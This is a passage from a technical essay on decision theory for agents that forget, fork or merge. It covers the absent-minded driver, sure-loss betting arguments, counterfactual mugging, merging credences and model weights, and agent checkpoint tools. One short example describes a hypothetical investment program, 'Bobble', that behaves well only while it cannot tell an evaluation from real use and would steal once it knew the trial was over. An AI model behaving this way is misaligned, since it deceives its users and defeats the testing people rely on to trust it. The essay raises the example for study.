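The driver also has an apparent reason to change the plan if he believes that he can now choose a new probability of continuing at this exit and any later one. With credence 3/5 in being at the first exit, he expects 1.60 from the original plan and 1.80 from continuing with probability 1/3. But he always reaches the first exit before the second, so he makes the change there, which lowers the average value of the trip from 1.33 to 1.00. An operator can prevent this loss by not letting a run edit the instructions that later runs will load.

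Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in 1997 that the driver controls only what he does at the exit where he is. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should treat a change of mind as a one-time event when he will face identical circumstances later. They remain undecided about how he should reason on the road, though in their first paper they call committing to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, build this commitment into their definition of equilibrium, in which players choose their strategies before the game and are bound by them.

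### A test by sure loss

Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reach a different answer and defend it with a Dutch book argument. They distinguish three destinations and two times, which makes six possibilities. Seeing an exit rules out only one of them, that it is already the second time and the driver is on the road to the disastrous area. Home and the motel therefore each keep two possibilities, and the disastrous area keeps one. The value of continuing with probability *p* becomes

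(8*p* − 6*p*²) / (1 + *p*),

which is highest at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. As they note, Schwarz had found the same answer for a driver who is an evidential thirder.

Their test uses two bets on whether the driver ends up somewhere safe, meaning home or the motel. The bookie offers the first bet before the trip and the second at every exit. Let *s* be the driver's credence in safety before the trip and *t* his credence at an exit. Milano and Perea prove that no bets of this form guarantee a loss if and only if

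*t* / (1 − *t*) = 2*s* / (1 − *s*).

The 2 appears because a driver who ends up safe makes the second bet twice.

They conclude that only their solution is both optimal at the exit and immune to a sure loss. But the theorem restricts how the driver changes his credence, and it allows any value of *p*. A causal thirder who continues with probability 2/3 has credence 2/3 in safety before the trip. At an exit his credence is 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1 = 4/5. Both sides of the equation are then 4, so he also passes the test. The case for 0.53 therefore depends on how the driver should choose at the exit, which the bets don't settle.

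Judged before the trip, each way of reasoning earns the following on average.

| What the driver does at each exit | Chance of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the best plan | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Follows Milano and Perea's solution | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Follows the only plan he would not revise if he could reset the probability for later exits too | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Always continues | 1 | 1.00 |

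Milano and Perea argue that the driver can't rationally commit to 2/3, because he would regret it at the exit. But they say he should choose 2/3 if he has to choose beforehand and can't change the plan on the way, and they compare him in that case to a passenger. An operator who writes an agent's policy before deployment is in the same position.

### Approving of a plan and finding the best one

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a causal thirder always approves of an optimal plan, provided that each run can randomize independently. Oesterheld and Conitzer later extended the result to the evidential double halfer who treats a choice as evidence only about runs with exactly the same observation. In the driver's case, every trip includes an exit, so seeing one leaves a double halfer's credences about the world unchanged. He also expects to use the same *p* throughout, so his calculation is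 the same as the one he made at the bar.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes how these results are related. The evidential double halfer accepts every optimal plan, and the causal thirder accepts every plan that the evidential double halfer accepts. Neither statement holds in reverse, so an agent can accept a plan that is far from the best.

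Conitzer's game with three runs shows how far. If each run presses Right with probability *p*, the expected payout in dollars is

200 + 300*p* − 1200*p*² + 800*p*³.

The best policy is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which pays about $221 on average. A causal thirder approves of this policy, but also approves of always pressing Right, which pays $100. If every prize is reduced by $200, the best policy gains about $21 on average, while always pressing Right is certain to lose $100. An evidential double halfer approves only of the best policy, because all three runs make the same observation.

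The evidential agent can get stuck with a worse plan when the observations differ. Suppose the purchasing agent orders tent frames, forgets which firm it used, and then orders covers. A matching set from firm A earns $30, a matching set from firm B earns $10, and parts that don't match earn nothing. If the plan is to use firm B for both orders, neither run can gain by changing only its own order. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with this structure.

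A thirder can also stick with an inferior plan because he values the whole trip differently once he is on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein report an observation by Grove and Halpern that the driver values his plan at 4/3 in the bar and at more than that at an exit. Suppose someone at each exit offers him 1.40 to end the trip there. The best policy is to accept, since 1.40 is more than 4/3. But a causal thirder who is following the original plan values carrying on at 1.60, so he refuses. If he expected to accept at the other exit, he would approve of accepting at this one too. He therefore keeps whichever plan he starts with, and an operator who wants the better one has to choose it for him.

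### How hard the search is

For an agent that never forgets, a computer can find the best policy quickly. Tewolde and colleagues show that forgetting makes the problem NP-hard, which means no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The value of a policy is a polynomial in its probabilities, like 4*p* − 3*p*², and finding a forgetful agent's best policy can be as hard as maximizing any such polynomial. The problem is hard even when the agent makes only one kind of observation.

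Plans that the agent merely approves of are easier to find. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that, if a modest error is acceptable, a computer can quickly find one for a causal thirder, or for an evidential double halfer with a limited number of actions at each observation. At very high precision, both problems belong to classes for which improving the plan step by step always works eventually but may take a huge number of steps.

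Often the approved plan is also the best one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tested eight algorithms on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the true optimum, finished only 17. One of the step-by-step methods, a variant of regret matching, reached a stable plan in 55, including problems with millions of possible situations. Among the problems reported in detail, the step-by-step methods also found the optimum wherever Gurobi had established it. However, the paper constructs an example in which they all reach a plan arbitrarily worse than the best.

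*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) applies a technique that can prove that no better plan exists, by writing the shortfall as a sum of squares. The driver's case takes one line:

4/3 − (4*p* − 3*p*²) = 3(*p* − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no plan is worth more than 4/3.

Avoiding a sure loss requires much less than this. The operator needs only a policy with a value of at least 0, and can calculate any candidate's value by going through the possible situations once. If the value is negative, refusing everything is better.

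The bookie may also adapt to the policy, in which case there may be no stable outcome. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a footballer chooses a side before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again before kicking. She gains 3 if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way, and otherwise loses 1. If both players choose sides at random, she breaks even on average, but she could average 1 by always choosing left. The goalkeeper would then always dive left, she would switch to the right, and they would never settle. An agent in a similar contest with a bookie can choose the policy with the best worst-case result, which is at least 0 if the agent can always refuse to bet.

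### What memory is worth

Berker and colleagues measure the loss from forgetting by dividing the best payoff achievable with full memory by the best achievable without it. A driver who remembered passing the first exit would always get home and earn 4 instead of 4/3, so the ratio is 3. They prove that an agent playing alone can lose from forgetting only if it faces the same situation more than once without knowing it or forgets something about a chance event.

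Their example of the first is Lenny, who has to choose left for the first half of *n* rounds and right for the second half, but whose memory resets each round. His best strategy is to toss a coin every round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. With four rounds that is 1 in 16, whereas a counter would let him succeed every time. Their example of the second is Dory, who sees one of *n* equally likely symbols and has to enter it twice, but forgets it after the first entry. She succeeds with probability 1/*n*.

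An operator might therefore save only the few facts that help most. Berker and colleagues show that choosing these facts is NP-hard, even with a tool that instantly finds the best policy for any given set of memories. A step counter is a natural first choice. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many actions have been taken, which rules out Lenny's problem and the driver's. Its methods apply to copies that keep such a count, but not to an agent that is unsure after a reset how often it has run.

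More memory can also do harm when other people respond to it. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, Alice tries out an investment program called Bobble before trusting it with her money. If Bobble can't tell the trial from real use, cheating would probably get it caught during the trial, so it behaves well throughout and both of them profit. If Bobble remembers that the trial is over, it will take the money. Alice foresees this and walks away, so both end up worse off. *Conditional Recall* (2025) studies a player who can decide in advance which of its own actions to forget. An agent with that ability might earn the trust of someone like Alice, if she could check that it had really forgotten.

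### Predictions as possible copies

A causal agent can sometimes approve of the best policy even when the other "run" is only a prediction. Newcomb's problem, with its $1,000 and its possible $1 million, is the simplest case. If the agent gives equal credence to being the real chooser and to being the predictor's simulation, Cooper and colleagues calculate that leaving the $1,000 is worth

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

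more than taking it.

The idea extends to a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and runs a simulation on tails. A thirder has credence 1/3 in being the simulation, so leaving the $1,000 is worth ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667. Calculated before the coin toss, the advantage of leaving it is $750,000 − $251,000 = $499,000. As with the bets in Sleeping Beauty, the two figures differ only by a factor of 1.5, so the agent makes the same choice either way.

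Randomizing can also keep the causal agent from losing money on average to the seller with two boxes, if she predicts its choice by running one trial copy. If each run uses fresh random numbers, the best policy is to choose the first box, the second box or neither with probability 1/3 each. The real agent then buys a box two thirds of the time. The box it buys contains the $3 with probability 2/3, so it gains $1 per purchase on average, or about 67 cents per visit. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the trial copy or the real buyer, all three choices look equally good, and it approves of the plan.

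Cooper and colleagues prove that imagined simulations can reproduce a prediction exactly only if its dependence on the agent's policy takes a particular polynomial form. If the dependence is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as desired. The approach fails when the dependence jumps. For example, no fixed number of simulated choices can reproduce a predictor that fills the box only if the agent's probability of leaving the $1,000 is at least 1/2. For some problems with jumps, they show that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes a causal agent approve of the best policy. They also show that the approach can fail when choices at different times are correlated even after the policies are fixed.

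### Paying when it can no longer help

The driver learns little or nothing at the exit that he didn't already know at the bar. It is harder to defend a plan that tells an agent to ignore clear news. Vladimir Nesov gave the standard example in 2009, under the name counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

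½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Now suppose the coin has landed tails and the agent knows it. Paying costs $100 and brings in nothing.

Critics of the policy say that an agent should choose the best option it has now. This fits Hedden's view that an agent's only options are the decisions it can make at the moment of choice. The $10,000 belonged to a possibility the agent has ruled out, and its earlier opinion about the coin is out of date.

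Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent should pay. An updateless agent works out which policy was best by its starting credences, then follows that policy given what it now observes. The theory's defenders point out that such agents earn more on average, and that any agent considering the offer before the toss would want to be one. They add that an updateless agent doesn't need a chance to promise beforehand, because it works out the policy when the request arrives.

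DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replies that if accepting such deals is the best policy in advance, a causal agent could also commit to it. The two theories then differ only where the agent had no chance to commit before the prediction. In those cases a causal theorist sees no reason to pay, because committing now can't change what the predictor has already done. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that if a predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent choosing a policy at any later time would still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

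An updateless agent also needs starting credences from which to choose its policy. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, paying if the digit is even and asking for money if it is odd. An agent that starts out uncertain about the digit should adopt a policy of paying when asked, but one that has already calculated that the digit is odd should refuse. The theory has to specify which starting credences to use. Comparing average earnings can't settle this, because the average depends on those credences.

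This dispute sometimes doesn't arise for software agents. Suppose a supplier makes its prediction after heads by restoring the agent's checkpoint and telling the copy that the coin landed tails. An agent that reads "tails" may then be that copy. Exactly one run reads "tails" whichever way the coin lands, so halfers and thirders both assign a credence of 1/2 to each run. If the agent cares about the company's real account, paying has an expected value of $4,950 even for a causal agent, the same as before the toss.

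Neither paying nor refusing exposes the agent to a sure loss here. An agent that refuses breaks even either way, and one that pays gains $10,000 after heads. The greater danger for an operator is fraud, because anyone can claim to have tossed a coin and ask for $100. If a fraction *h* of these schemes is genuine and the rest are fraudulent, a policy of paying is worth 4,950*h* − 100(1 − *h*) dollars per scheme. This is positive only if *h* is above about 2 percent, and an agent known to pay would soon attract enough swindlers to push *h* below that.

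## Merging the beliefs and goals of forked copies

A policy chosen in advance can guide forked copies while they are apart, but the operator may later want to merge them into a single agent. If the copies kept full logs, the operator can restore the checkpoint from the moment of the fork and have it conditionalize on all the logs at once. But often the operator has only the copies' conclusions, such as two different credences in rain, and needs a rule for combining them.

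### Multiply, then divide by the starting credence

Let *P*(*w*) be the agent's credence in world *w* at the fork. Afterwards the first copy learns E and the second learns F. Assume that E and F are independent given *w*, so that someone who already knew which world was actual could not use one copy's news to predict the other's. An agent that had learned both would have a credence in *w* proportional to

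*P*(*w*) × *P*(E given *w*) × *P*(F given *w*).

The first copy's credence in *w* is proportional to *P*(*w*) × *P*(E given *w*), and the second copy's to *P*(*w*) × *P*(F given *w*). Multiplying the two credences counts *P*(*w*) twice, so the merge has to divide by it once:

merged credence in *w* = *c* × *P*(*w* given E) × *P*(*w* given F) / *P*(*w*),

where *c* makes the merged credences add up to 1.

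The two copies in the earlier forecast example start at a credence of 0.5 in rain, and each reads its own forecast, which is right 80 percent of the time. If both forecasts are now for rain, both copies move to 0.8. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28 for rain and 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.08 for dry weather, so the merged credence in rain is 1.28 / 1.36 = 16/17, or about 0.94. Averaging would leave it at 0.8, the same as after one forecast.

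Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call rules of this type multiplicative. For *n* copies, the merge multiplies all *n* credences and divides by *P*(*w*) to the power *n* − 1. They prove that, if nobody gives any world a credence of zero, multiplicative rules are the only ones that give the same result whether one member of a group learns something before the merge or the whole group learns it afterwards. Their example is a panel of climate experts who all arrive at 0.9 from a much lower starting point, each on separate private evidence. The panel knows more than any of its members, so its credence should be above 0.9.

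The merged credence can differ from the copies' credences even when no copy is confident. Suppose an agent's credence that a supplier will deliver late was 0.2 when it was forked into two copies, and each copy then found an independent warning sign that raised its credence to 0.5. Combining both signs gives a merged credence of 0.8.

### Counting old evidence twice

Now suppose the agent's credence was already 0.8 when the operator forked it, and neither copy has learned anything since. The formula gives 0.8 again, because it divides by the 0.8 from the fork. An operator who leaves out the division gets 16/17, because the forecast that first brought the agent's credence to 0.8 counts twice, once through each copy. If the operator forks and merges the agent this way every night, its credence rises to 0.94, then 0.996, then 0.99998, without any new evidence.

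A bookie who knows about the missing division can make a sure profit with two trades. On Monday the bookie pays the agent 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and on Tuesday sells it back for 94 cents. The agent loses 14 cents whether or not it rains. Dietrich and List find plain multiplication plausible only for people who share no background information, whereas forked copies share all their information from before the fork.

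Copies may also keep receiving the same evidence after the fork. Suppose both start with a credence of 0.5 in rain and read the same bulletin, which favours rain by 4 to 1. Each then reads a different private forecast that favours rain by 2 to 1, so each copy's odds are now 8 to 1. The evidence supports 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, but multiplying the copies' odds and dividing by the odds at the fork gives 64 to 1, because the bulletin counts twice. The operator should instead divide by the odds that the shared evidence alone supports, here 4 to 1 (a credence of 0.8), which requires a record of which messages went to both copies. With three or more copies, some evidence may have reached only two of them, and Dietrich and List note that the rule then has to account for the overlaps step by step.

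### What averaging costs

An agent that will merge by averaging can be exploited with the three bets Lewis used against agents that do not conditionalize. Before the fork, the agent's credence that both forecasts will be for rain is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. Its credence in rain given two such forecasts is 16/17, but after the merge it will sell a bet on rain at 0.80.

| | Both forecasts for rain, rain | Both forecasts for rain, dry | Any other forecasts |
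|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket, bought before the fork for $0.941 | +$0.059 | −$0.941 | $0 |
| Rain ticket, sold after the merge for $0.80 | −$0.200 | +$0.800 | no sale |
| Side ticket, bought for $0.048, pays $0.141 | +$0.093 | +$0.093 | −$0.048 |
| Total | −$0.048 | −$0.048 | −$0.048 |

The agent loses 4.8 cents on each one-dollar ticket. The bookie needs no information that the merged agent lacks, since an average of 0.80 can arise only from two forecasts for rain. A matching set of bets on two forecasts for dry weather doubles the loss to 9.6 cents. The correct merge prevents both losses because it gives the credence that the agent would have reached by conditionalizing on E and F. By Skyrms's theorem, such bets cannot exploit an agent that updates this way.

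The formula fails in the other direction if the operator wrongly assumes independence. If both copies read the same forecast, their merged credence should be 0.8. An agent that knows this before the fork, but will still move to 16/17 (about 0.941), loses 0.5 × (0.941 − 0.8), or about 7 cents.

### When every copy gets the same news

Some people defend merging credences by weighted averaging, which statisticians call linear pooling. Dietrich and List report that if there are more than two possible worlds, weighted averages are the only rules that meet two conditions. The merged credence in any claim must depend only on the copies' credences in that claim, and if all the copies have the same credences, the merge must keep them. The first condition lets an operator merge the copies' views about rain without knowing their views about generators, and it prevents anyone from changing the result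 for one claim by adding others to the list.

As *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes, Dalkey showed in 1975 that linear pooling does not commute with conditionalization, so the merged credence can depend on whether the copies merge before or after learning. Suppose two copies have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in rain, and both can read a new bulletin that favours rain by 4 to 1. If the operator averages first, the merged credence is 0.5 and the bulletin raises it to 0.80. If the copies read the bulletin first, they move to 0.94 and 0.5, which average to 0.72.

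A company that always quotes the average of its copies' credences can lose money through this gap. Suppose the bulletin has an 80 percent chance of appearing before a wet Saturday and a 20 percent chance before a dry one. Today's averages give a probability of 0.5 for the bulletin and 0.80 for rain given the bulletin. The bookie sells the company a conditional ticket at 80 cents, buys it back at the new average of 72 cents if the bulletin appears, and adds the usual side ticket. The company loses about 4 cents whether or not the bulletin appears.

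The order of averaging and updating doesn't matter if the copies agree on how likely the bulletin was, according to *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024). Here they disagreed, because the copy at 0.8 gave the bulletin a probability of 0.68 and the copy at 0.2 gave it 0.32. The company could fix this by using these probabilities as the weights once the bulletin appears, which gives 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80, the same as averaging first. An average of two sets of credences obeys conditionalization only if weight shifts towards the copy that gave the evidence a higher probability.

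Geometric pooling avoids the problem while keeping the weights fixed. For two copies with equal weights, it multiplies their credences in each world, takes the square root and normalizes the results. With two outcomes, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds. Odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 pool to even odds, which the bulletin then raises to 4 to 1. If the copies read the bulletin before pooling, their odds become 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean is again 4 to 1.

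Christian Genest showed in 1984, as Dietrich and List present his result, that geometric pooling always has this property and also preserves unanimity. A shared piece of evidence multiplies every copy's credence in *w* by the same factor *L*(*w*). The pool raises those factors to powers that add up to 1, so the merged credence is also multiplied by *L*(*w*). A rule without this property gives an advantage to anyone who controls the timing of news. For example, a supplier could release a reassuring letter just before or just after the merge, whichever raised the merged credence more. Geometric pooling with fixed weights is not the only rule that meets Genest's conditions, since the weights may also vary with the opinions in certain ways.

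Geometric pooling still underuses private evidence because it counts each copy's evidence at half strength. Two copies that reach 0.8 on separate forecasts stay at 0.8, so an agent that will merge this way loses the same 4.8 cents as one that averages. Merging with an idle copy makes the forecast worse. If one copy has reached 0.8 and the other has learned nothing and is still at 0.5, the geometric pool is 0.67 and the average is 0.65. The correct merge is 0.8, because the idle copy has no evidence to contribute. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) traces the difference between the geometric and multiplicative rules to whether the same evidence updates every opinion, as the geometric rule assumes, or one opinion is updated by evidence of its own.

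Geometric pooling can still give the correct answer if the copies pool their credences in complete descriptions of the world, including what each copy read. Each copy has ruled out every world in which its own forecast was for dry weather, and geometric pooling gives zero credence to any world that either copy has ruled out. Two worlds remain: rain with two forecasts for rain, which had a credence of 0.32 at the fork, and dry weather with two forecasts for rain, which had 0.02. Their ratio gives the correct odds of rain, 16 to 1. Linear pooling does not benefit in the same way, because it keeps worlds that only one copy has ruled out. But copies that can exchange such detailed credences could usually exchange the forecasts instead.

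### When nobody knows how much the copies share

Suppose two forked copies each estimate Saturday's attendance with an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a variance of 1/2. If both relied on the same ticket-sales figure and so made the same error, the variance stays at 1. In general, if the errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance is (1 + *ρ*)/2. Engineers who combine readings from several sensors often don't know how correlated the errors are, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating such estimates as independent makes the combined one overconfident.

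Covariance intersection avoids this. It combines estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂, with variances *V*₁ and *V*₂, as follows:

1/*V* = *a*/*V*₁ + (1 − *a*)/*V*₂,

*x*/*V* = *a* *x*₁/*V*₁ + (1 − *a*) *x*₂/*V*₂,

where *a* is a number from 0 to 1. For the two attendance estimates *V* is 1 whatever the value of *a*, so the method claims no gain in precision, as *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains with the same figures. The true variance can be smaller than the claimed one, but never larger.

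Covariance intersection is more useful when the copies are good at different things. Suppose one copy's estimates of attendance and catering costs have variances of 1 and 4, and the other's have variances of 4 and 1. Either copy alone has a total variance of 5. Combining them with equal weights (*a* = 1/2) gives each estimate a variance of 1.6, for a total of 3.2. If the copies' errors were independent, the total could be reduced to 1.6.

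*State Estimation* (2026) gives the guarantee for covariance intersection for every value of *a*. It also notes that the method treats all the data as fully correlated, so it can't exploit independent evidence. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, prove that no other method gives a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. This need not hold for three or more estimates. *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) identifies covariance intersection as a special case of geometric pooling with optimized weights, which explains why it is conservative about private evidence, as geometric pooling is.

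Caution of this kind protects an operator from overconfidence, but a bookie can exploit an agent that is too cautious. Suppose that before the fork the agent thinks it equally likely that the copies will read the same forecast or two independent ones, and that the operator won't be able to tell which. Its credence that both copies will report rain is then 0.42, and its credence in rain given those reports is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. A geometric merge gives 0.80 and loses 2.4 cents to Lewis's bets. Multiplying as if the forecasts were certainly independent gives 0.94 and loses 3.5 cents. An agent with any definite opinion about the overlap avoids these losses only if it uses that opinion in the merge. Covariance intersection suits an operator who has no such opinion, or who would pay a few cents to avoid ordering food for a crowd that never comes.

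### Merging goals

Copies can also come back with different goals. Suppose the operator lends one copy to each of two clients, who edit their copies' instructions and beliefs about the weather and then decide to share a single agent. Call a merge Pareto if the merged agent never chooses an option when every party prefers another available one. If the clients still had the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi would imply that a Pareto agent maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, so they would only have to negotiate the weights.

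The theorem fails when the clients' beliefs also differ. Suppose the first client is 90 percent sure it will rain and the second is 90 percent sure it will stay dry. A bookie offers a deal in which the client who is right gains $10 and the other loses $80. Each client expects to gain 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $80 = $1, so both want the deal, and a Pareto agent has to take it.

Suppose the merged agent has a single credence *m* in rain. It then values the first client's part of the deal at 10*m* − 80(1 − *m*), which is positive only if *m* is above 8/9. The second client's part is positive only if *m* is below 1/9. For any credence in between, both parts have negative expected value, so the agent refuses the deal however it weighs the two clients. Raising the $80 towards $90 moves these limits towards 0.9 and 0.1. A credence above 0.9 or below 0.1 doesn't help, because the agent would then refuse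 some bets that would pay both clients and that both want. So the agent has to adopt one client's credence exactly. Even then, it expects a heavy loss on the other client's part, and it will take every such deal only if it gives that client's goals no weight.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, prove the general result that one member dictates a group's beliefs if the group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, respects unanimous beliefs and always satisfies the Pareto condition. Philippe Mongin extended this result in 1995. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by applying the Pareto condition only to choices that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The merged agent can then use a weighted average of the copies' beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities.

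The weaker condition makes good sense for an operator with a shared account. The bookie's deal costs the two clients a total of $70 whether or not it rains, so if one company is paying for both, the full Pareto condition requires it to lose $70.

### Giving more weight to whoever predicts better

Clients with separate accounts may still want an agent that acts on both of their opinions. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe how such an agent would have to work. A robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Splitting the cake is worth 20 to each of them, but each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour.

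No robot with one fixed set of weights can match this. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Above that range, Alice gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and below it, Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options score equally, but Critch and Russell show that even then the robot can't give both Alice and Bob 27.

They prove that a Pareto agent has to evaluate each option separately under each party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it is worth 20. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's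 formula.

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that acts for two parties and placed it on a simulated frozen lake. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every step would go as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed it would slip on 20 percent of its steps. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful step multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8. After eight steps, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a slippery world, the first step failed. The first party had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

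Whether a bookie can exploit such an agent depends on whether its clients care about the same account. If they do, the rule is conditionalization from a weighted average of their starting credences, with the same shift in weights that repaired the company's average after the bulletin, so the converse theorem rules out a sure loss. If the accounts are separate, the agent may accept the bookie's deal on the weather, which gains $10 for whichever client is right but loses $70 in total for certain. The clients can do better without the bookie. If $80 is the most that either will risk, they can have the agent move $80 from whoever is wrong to whoever is right. Each then expects to gain $64, and no money leaves the two accounts.

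The shifting weights also make the agent exploitable by anyone who can influence what it observes. On the frozen lake, someone who wanted the agent at goal 2 would only need to make it slip once. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's starting beliefs and still disagree. Without this assumption, a client who had already peeked at the cake could gain control of the robot with what looked like an honest prediction. If forked copies disagree only because they have read different forecasts, they should share the forecasts, which would resolve the disagreement.

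The losing party may also want to leave. Desai and colleagues simulated each party's expected reward from points along the agent's route. The party that wanted goal 2 stayed optimistic until the agent turned, and then its expected reward fell sharply. An operator can't rely on this kind of merge unless both parties remain bound to it after one has lost.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) keeps more of ordinary rationality and less of the Pareto condition. Dietrich requires the group to maximize expected utility at every moment and to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The only rules that meet these requirements, along with continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically. Combining both linearly works at any one moment but fails over time, as it did for the company that lost 4 cents by averaging. Under Dietrich's rule, with equal weights,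 Alice and Bob's robot would put the chance of a red cake at 0.5 and cut the cake in half. Nobody could use a public bulletin to force a sure loss on it, but both owners would have preferred the bet.

### Averaging the weights of models

In machine learning, "merging" instead means combining several trained neural networks into one by combining their parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that a network's behaviour depends on. The simplest merge described in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) averages each parameter across the networks. *BUMP* (2026) distinguishes this from ensembling, in which all the networks keep running and only their outputs are combined. Averaging the output probabilities is linear pooling, and averaging their logarithms and normalizing is geometric pooling, so an ensemble has the problems of whichever method it uses.

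Averaging the parameters of two copies can change a credence they share, which neither pooling rule would do. Take a toy network with two parameters whose product is the logarithm of its odds on rain. One copy has parameters 1 and 1.386, and the other has −1 and −1.386. Both products are 1.386, so both copies give rain odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. The averaged parameters are 0 and 0, so the merged network's credence is 0.5. Engineers avoid this by merging networks that started from the same one. *ACLArena* (2026), which studies agents trained in several stages, explains that checkpoints with a common starting point stay in a connected region of parameter space, where averaging makes sense.

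There is nevertheless a real connection to the merge formula. Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, treats each trained network as a probability distribution over possible parameters. Let *q*₀ be the distribution for the original network and *q*₁ and *q*₂ those for two networks trained further from it on different tasks. The merged distribution is proportional to

*q*₀ × (*q*₁/*q*₀)^*α* × (*q*₂/*q*₀)^*α*.

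With *α* = 1, this is *q*₁*q*₂/*q*₀, the product of the two results divided by the starting point, as for forked copies. With *α* = 1/2, it is geometric pooling.

If every distribution is a bell curve of the same width, the formula reduces to arithmetic on the parameters. Suppose a parameter started at 1.0 and training moved it to 1.2 in one network and 1.3 in the other. With *α* = 1/2, the merged value is the average, 1.25. With *α* = 1, it is 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, which keeps both changes in full. Engineers call this second method task arithmetic and usually tune *α* by trial and error.

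Khan stresses that the merged network differs from the one that training on all the data together would have produced. He derives terms for the difference, which measure how badly the simple distributions approximate what each network learned. Bui, Le Van and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space*, also derive plain averaging from bell curves, along with a variant that gives more weight to parameters that matter more for a task. They must also assume that the tasks provide independent evidence. When they merged seven image-recognition networks, the merged parameters were far from those of individual networks much more often than bell curves would imply. A distribution with heavier tails, which limits the influence of extreme changes, fitted better and produced better merged networks.

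These distributions are over parameters, whereas the bookie's bets are on rain. A merged network can score well on every task and still give a poor price for a particular ticket. If the operator forks the purchasing agent without training the copies further, their parameters are identical, so averaging them changes nothing. What the copies have learned about Saturday is in their notes, which averaging doesn't combine. If the operator does train the copies separately, a bookie who obtains both sets of parameters can average them before the operator does and see what prices the merged agent would give. With the toy network, the bookie would sell a rain ticket to either copy for 80 cents and buy it back from the merged agent for 50.

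## What agent software restores, forks and merges, and what it cannot undo

Most current agents are programs built around a language model. The program sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, carries out the action the model proposes, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats. The model's parameters usually stay the same, so Tuesday's agent differs from Monday's in its conversation, files and running programs. Restoring a checkpoint resets only the parts that the checkpoint contains.

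### What a checkpoint contains

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve checkpoint systems. Five, including LangGraph and CrewAI, save the state that the agent framework manages, such as the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps. LangGraph saves this state after every step, and an operator can resume from the latest checkpoint or start a new branch from an earlier one. Four others (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cline and Hermes) save the project files the agent is working on. The remaining three (E2B, CRAB and DeltaBox) save a whole sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, memory and running programs. One E2B snapshot can start several sandboxes, so operators can also use it to fork an agent.

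Wang and Zheng noted in early 2026 that Claude Code's snapshots cover individual files but miss changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package.

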